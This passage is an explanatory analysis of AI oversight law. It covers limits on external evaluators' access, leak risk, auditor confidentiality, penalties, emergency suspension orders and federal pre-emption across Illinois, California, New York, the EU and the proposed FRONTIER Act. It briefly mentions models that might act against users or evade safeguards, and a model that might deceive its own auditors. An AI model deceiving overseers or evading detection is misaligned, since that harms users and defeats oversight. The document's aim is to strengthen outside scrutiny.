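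EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the pilot and limited its access. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If Apollo later reports finding no such behaviour, readers will need to know whether it had enough access to find any.

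Apollo can warn readers about this because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". A developer gives up little by agreeing to this, since an examiner can disclose that it did not see the training logs without revealing what is in them. The July FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to make such disclosures. Illinois does not require them and lets developers impose "confidentiality requirements", which a developer might try to use to prevent them.

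### Leaks and the cost of shallow access

The worst leak would be the theft of a model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards and the developer could not get the copy back. Weights are large, so limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them slows theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it at a limit of one gigabyte a day would take about 1,000 days. Examiners don't need a copy, because they can run their tests on the developer's machines and take away only the results, which are usually much smaller.

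Limits on data transfer do not protect a training method that someone can remember or describe on one page. To protect such secrets, developers depend more on contracts, trade-secret law and limiting how many people know them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR already limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

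The paper also suggests having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could ask the system whether any of 10,000 internal messages mentions pressure to skip a test, without reading the rest. But the auditor would have to trust the system. Using the developer's own model would be unwise, particularly if the audit concerns whether that model deceives people.

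How much an examiner adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already have access. Sharing a secret with six outsiders increases the number of people who know it by 0.2% if 3,000 employees already do, but by 12% if only 50 do. An examiner with several clients is also an attractive target for spies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so one breach at METR could have exposed information about four rivals.

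The harm from shallow access is harder to see than the harm from a leak, because nobody knows what the examiner would have found with deeper access. A report that misses a danger may look clean until something goes wrong, whereas a leak is visible and a company can blame someone for it. Developers therefore have a reason to be too cautious about access. They also bear most of the commercial losses from a leak, while the public would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

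Restricting what examiners can take away usually makes more sense than restricting what they can see. A developer can let an auditor read every test record in a locked room without letting the records leave. The auditor still needs some way to preserve its evidence, and someone other than the developer should be able to overrule a redaction.

Examiners also need permission to break confidentiality in an emergency. The July FRONTIER Act would give IVOs this permission by requiring them to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary of Commerce. The Illinois Act gives auditors no similar duty or explicit right. Its whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes an outside auditor. An auditor that had signed a strict confidentiality agreement and then discovered a serious danger might not know whether it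 could warn anyone but the developer. Illinois could fix this by refusing to enforce any agreement that prevents an auditor from telling the state about a danger.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that is valuable to competitors in 2026 may be obsolete by 2029, though instructions for making a weapon would still be dangerous. Illinois requires developers to keep redacted information for five years, and the July bill has a similar rule, but neither requires them to publish it once the reason for secrecy has passed.

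## Penalties, emergency orders and overlapping laws

A bad finding has modest legal consequences under the US state laws. An attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in Illinois and New York, but no official can suspend a model under these laws. The European Commission can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order an immediate stop to a dangerous model, and would punish anyone who ignored the order.

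### Fines and who may seek them

The last column applies each maximum to a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Alphabet owns Google.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Who may seek or impose it | For a company of Alphabet's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | $1 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | $1 million |
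| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | About $10.5 billion |
| July FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | $365 million for a year-long violation |
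| July FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US attorney general | $3.65 billion for a year-long violation |

A $1 million penalty equals about 90 seconds of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. For the smallest company that Illinois counts as large, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, it equals about 0.2% of that revenue.

The total penalty can depend more on the number of violations than on the maximum for each one, and the Illinois General Assembly did not define how to count them. In the audit example, 41 employees used a model before its biological-weapons test had finished. The developer would count that as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If a court counted each employee separately, the maximum could reach $121 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 40. Penalties under the July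 bill before the U.S. House of Representatives depend on the number of days instead, so a test that was 21 days late could bring a penalty of up to $21 million.

The Illinois penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $10 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Section 25 sets no penalty if it fails to do so. California's law has the same gap. The July FRONTIER Act would let the government fine any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules.

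Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois Act. But the Act leaves other laws intact, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and use a published audit report as evidence. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### When a developer refuses scrutiny

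An Illinois developer that never hires an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation. The hypothetical audit in an earlier section cost $2 million, so refusing could be cheaper than complying, at least in the first year. The Act does not expressly allow the attorney general to ask a court to order an audit.

A developer might also hire an auditor but withhold the server logs. Section 25 does not list refusing access as a violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the logs is not the audit "required by subsection (d)", which entitles auditors to the materials they need.

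A developer that does not file its yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency can impose this penalty after a hearing, without going to court.

The July FRONTIER Act would make refusing outside scrutiny much more expensive. A very large developer that refused for a year to hire a licensed examiner (IVO) or give it access could owe $365 million for that violation alone. A court could also order the developer to comply, which would probably worry a rich company more than the fine. An IVO could refer violations to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme. A state attorney general could also sue, but the case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

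Section 5 of the bill seems to contain a mistake in its list of punishable violations. The list includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general join and imposes no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers and IVOs to keep unredacted reports for five years. The drafters may have meant to list (l) instead. An IVO that knowingly misled the government would face no fine under Section 5, though it could lose its licence.

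In the European Union, refusing the AI Office access to a model, or giving it misleading information, can lead to the same maximum fine as breaking the main safety duties. Before fining a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the voluntary Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine, although breaking the Code is not itself an offence.

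### When the examiner reports a failure

**An adverse audit report is not itself a violation in Illinois.** Section 25 penalises a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited misleading statement
- fails to have the audit done
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- does not comply with its own framework.

The auditor's report can be evidence of one of these violations. If it described the late biological-weapons test, the attorney general would still have to sue over the broken promise and prove that staff used the model too early. The report would show investigators where to look, but the attorney general would normally receive only a redacted copy and would probably have to demand the logs during the lawsuit.

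Some adverse findings would lead to no penalty. Weak internal controls are not a listed violation, so if an auditor reported that the head of safety could not delay a release, the attorney general could act only if the developer had promised stronger controls in its framework or had misled the public about its controls.

Audits and IVO reports under the July FRONTIER Act would have much the same status.

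These penalties may not deter a company that gains by breaking the rules. Suppose the developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $2.3 billion every three weeks, skips a test to release a model three weeks early. If the early release raises sales by 1% over those three weeks, the company gains $23 million in revenue. If California, New York and Illinois each sought the maximum for a first violation, the penalties would total $3 million.

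Companies have reasons besides fines to avoid a bad report, since business customers may ask to see it and a second violation is harder to excuse. Very large fines could encourage developers to promise less in their frameworks, which they write themselves. A fine that grows with revenue, as in the EU, works best alongside minimum requirements that a company cannot weaken by rewriting its framework.

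### When the danger is imminent

Illinois requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The authority can warn people or open a criminal investigation, but the Act does not let it shut the model down.

Under Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. An IVO's referral or any other evidence could prompt an order.

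The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them.

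An order could cover development, release or internal use. It could stop everything or only some uses. In the earlier IVO example, where an update had made a filter inadequate, the Secretary could ban use of the model for laboratory questions until the developer had installed a better filter, while still allowing people to use it to write software.

The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and helps to violate it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model or distilling it into a smaller one. The order does not bind people who have already downloaded the weights and act independently of the developer.

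The table continues the IVO example, in which the IVO concludes on 10 August 2029 that the danger is imminent. It assumes that everyone uses all the time the bill allows after the order.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 August | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary |
| 15 August | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 18 August | The Secretary must have sent Congress a copy |
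| 25 August | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 24 September | The Secretary must have decided the case |
| 29 September | The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless a final order has replaced it |
| 28 December | A final order issued on 29 September lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, so a developer can shorten the process by requesting a hearing sooner. If the developer requested a hearing on 16 August and the Secretary decided on 26 August, the order would end on 2 September unless a final order had replaced it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. A final order can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current evidence.

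At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge the objection to it.

A developer can separately ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must withdraw the order if the developer has met its conditions or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

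Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except to hear a constitutional claim. Once the final order was issued, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would ask only whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully.

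Deliberately breaking an order would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A manager who told staff to keep using a suspended model could go to prison, whereas the other fines would fall mainly on the company.

The delay before court review is the hardest part to justify. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns about $110 million a day, so a mistaken order against its main model could cost it billions in 45 days, and it might permanently lose customers to a competitor. But if an attacker is already using a model to make a virus, waiting even a week for a judge could be disastrous. Allowing a court to hear an urgent challenge after perhaps ten days, with the order still in force, would protect developers better without slowing the first response.

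The bill would also limit political pressure by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt. These provisions might not prevent another export-licence demand like the one Anthropic received in June, because an administration could justify it on other grounds, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

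Trahan's office released a section-by-section summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would let the government block dangerous models. The time limits above come from the July text and may have changed.

### Complying through a federal rule

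A company that several governments regulate may have to prove much the same thing to each of them. Section 17 of the Illinois Act partly solves this by letting a developer declare that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the Act, if the state agency has designated that document as equivalent.

To qualify, the federal rule must require incident reporting at least as strict as Illinois's and aim to control catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least equivalent to the state's. A developer therefore could not avoid the Illinois audit by complying with a federal law that required only published safety plans.

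No current federal rule seems to qualify under Section 17. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the European Code would not count even if its outside tests were stricter, because the section covers only federal rules.

The July FRONTIER Act might qualify on incident reporting, since it has the same 72-hour deadline and covers more incidents. Its audit is less certain to qualify, because the auditor would check compliance with the framework, not incident reporting itself. The agency could reasonably decide either way. The question matters more under Trahan's revised bill, which would leave stronger state laws in force.

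Under Section 17, a developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rule violates the Illinois Act. But Section 25 does not list that violation, so the attorney general might be unable to seek a penalty unless the same conduct also broke a duty that Section 25 does list.

California has a narrower equivalence clause, which covers only incident reporting.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

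Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called pre-emption. Technology companies often favour it because one national rule is easier to follow than many state ones. Opponents worry that Congress will remove state protections and put little in their place.

In 2025, a proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. President Trump continued to press for pre-emption, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

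Trump signed an executive order on the subject the next month. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a proposal for federal legislation. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The administration followed it with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* contrasts the administration's approach with a bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn that would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it.

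Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. A broad ruling for xAI could help developers challenge other disclosure requirements, including those in SB 53, which is not at issue in the case.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the clause could have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would have exempted laws of general application and rules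 on what happens after a model's release, such as those on companion chatbots.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition to the compromise from industry, civil society and labour groups. In a commentary, LawAI opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

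The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the override of state law to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. But it removed the three-year limit, so the override would have lasted until Congress changed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases.

The bill's effect on existing state laws is less clear. It would have forbidden states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The Foundation for American Innovation says the override applies to new state laws. On that reading, Illinois's audit requirement might have survived because it was already enacted. But the ban on enforcement suggests that the drafters also meant to cover existing laws, and "new" could mean any obligation that the federal bill does not impose.

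The override would have taken effect on enactment, a year before the federal duties to have a framework and an audit. If it did cover existing laws, California could not have enforced its framework requirement during that year, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. The override might have spared California's register of auditors, because the register regulates auditors rather than developers.

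ARI objected to the override and pointed out that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably have remained in force, because they are not among the three subjects.

In September 2026, the coalition behind ARI's letter asked the Senate for a "strong floor", meaning federal minimum standards that states could exceed. It warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Anthropic's draft bill still included some pre-emption of state law in October. By 4 December, the three main congressional proposals all preserved stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

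A federal minimum avoids the worst outcome, a weak national law replacing a stronger state one, but it does not give companies the single standard they want. Equivalence clauses like Section 17 could help, because they let a state accept a federal audit that is good enough and still require its own if the federal one is weak.

### One developer's duties in 2027 and 2028

The table lists the main duties that enacted law places on a developer with revenue well above $500 million that has trained models using more than 10^26 operations and offers them in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. It assumes that no new law changes these duties.

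| Place | 2027 | New in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Follow a published framework and review it yearly; publish transparency reports; send internal-use summaries; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York | File a disclosure statement; meet framework, transparency and internal-use duties like California's; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; publish transparency reports; send internal-use summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | Follow a published framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
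| European Union | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents; from 2 August, do the same for models released before August 2025 | None |

Because much of this work overlaps, the developer can probably write one framework for all three states and publish one transparency report for each new model. If it reports on internal use every three months, it will send 12 summaries a year, but it may be able to send all three states the same document each time. For an incident that all three states cover, it makes sense to report to each state within 72 hours, though a life-threatening incident may require a report within 24 hours.

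In the first year of Illinois's rules, transparency reports must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. A developer that already has a framework for California can use that one.

Illinois also requires the developer to give staff who work on critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and must share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in a report. These duties start in January 2027, a year before compulsory audits begin.

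Enacted US law requires only one outside examination of this developer over the two years, the 2028 Illinois audit. If the developer has signed the European Code, it has also agreed to outside testing in both years.
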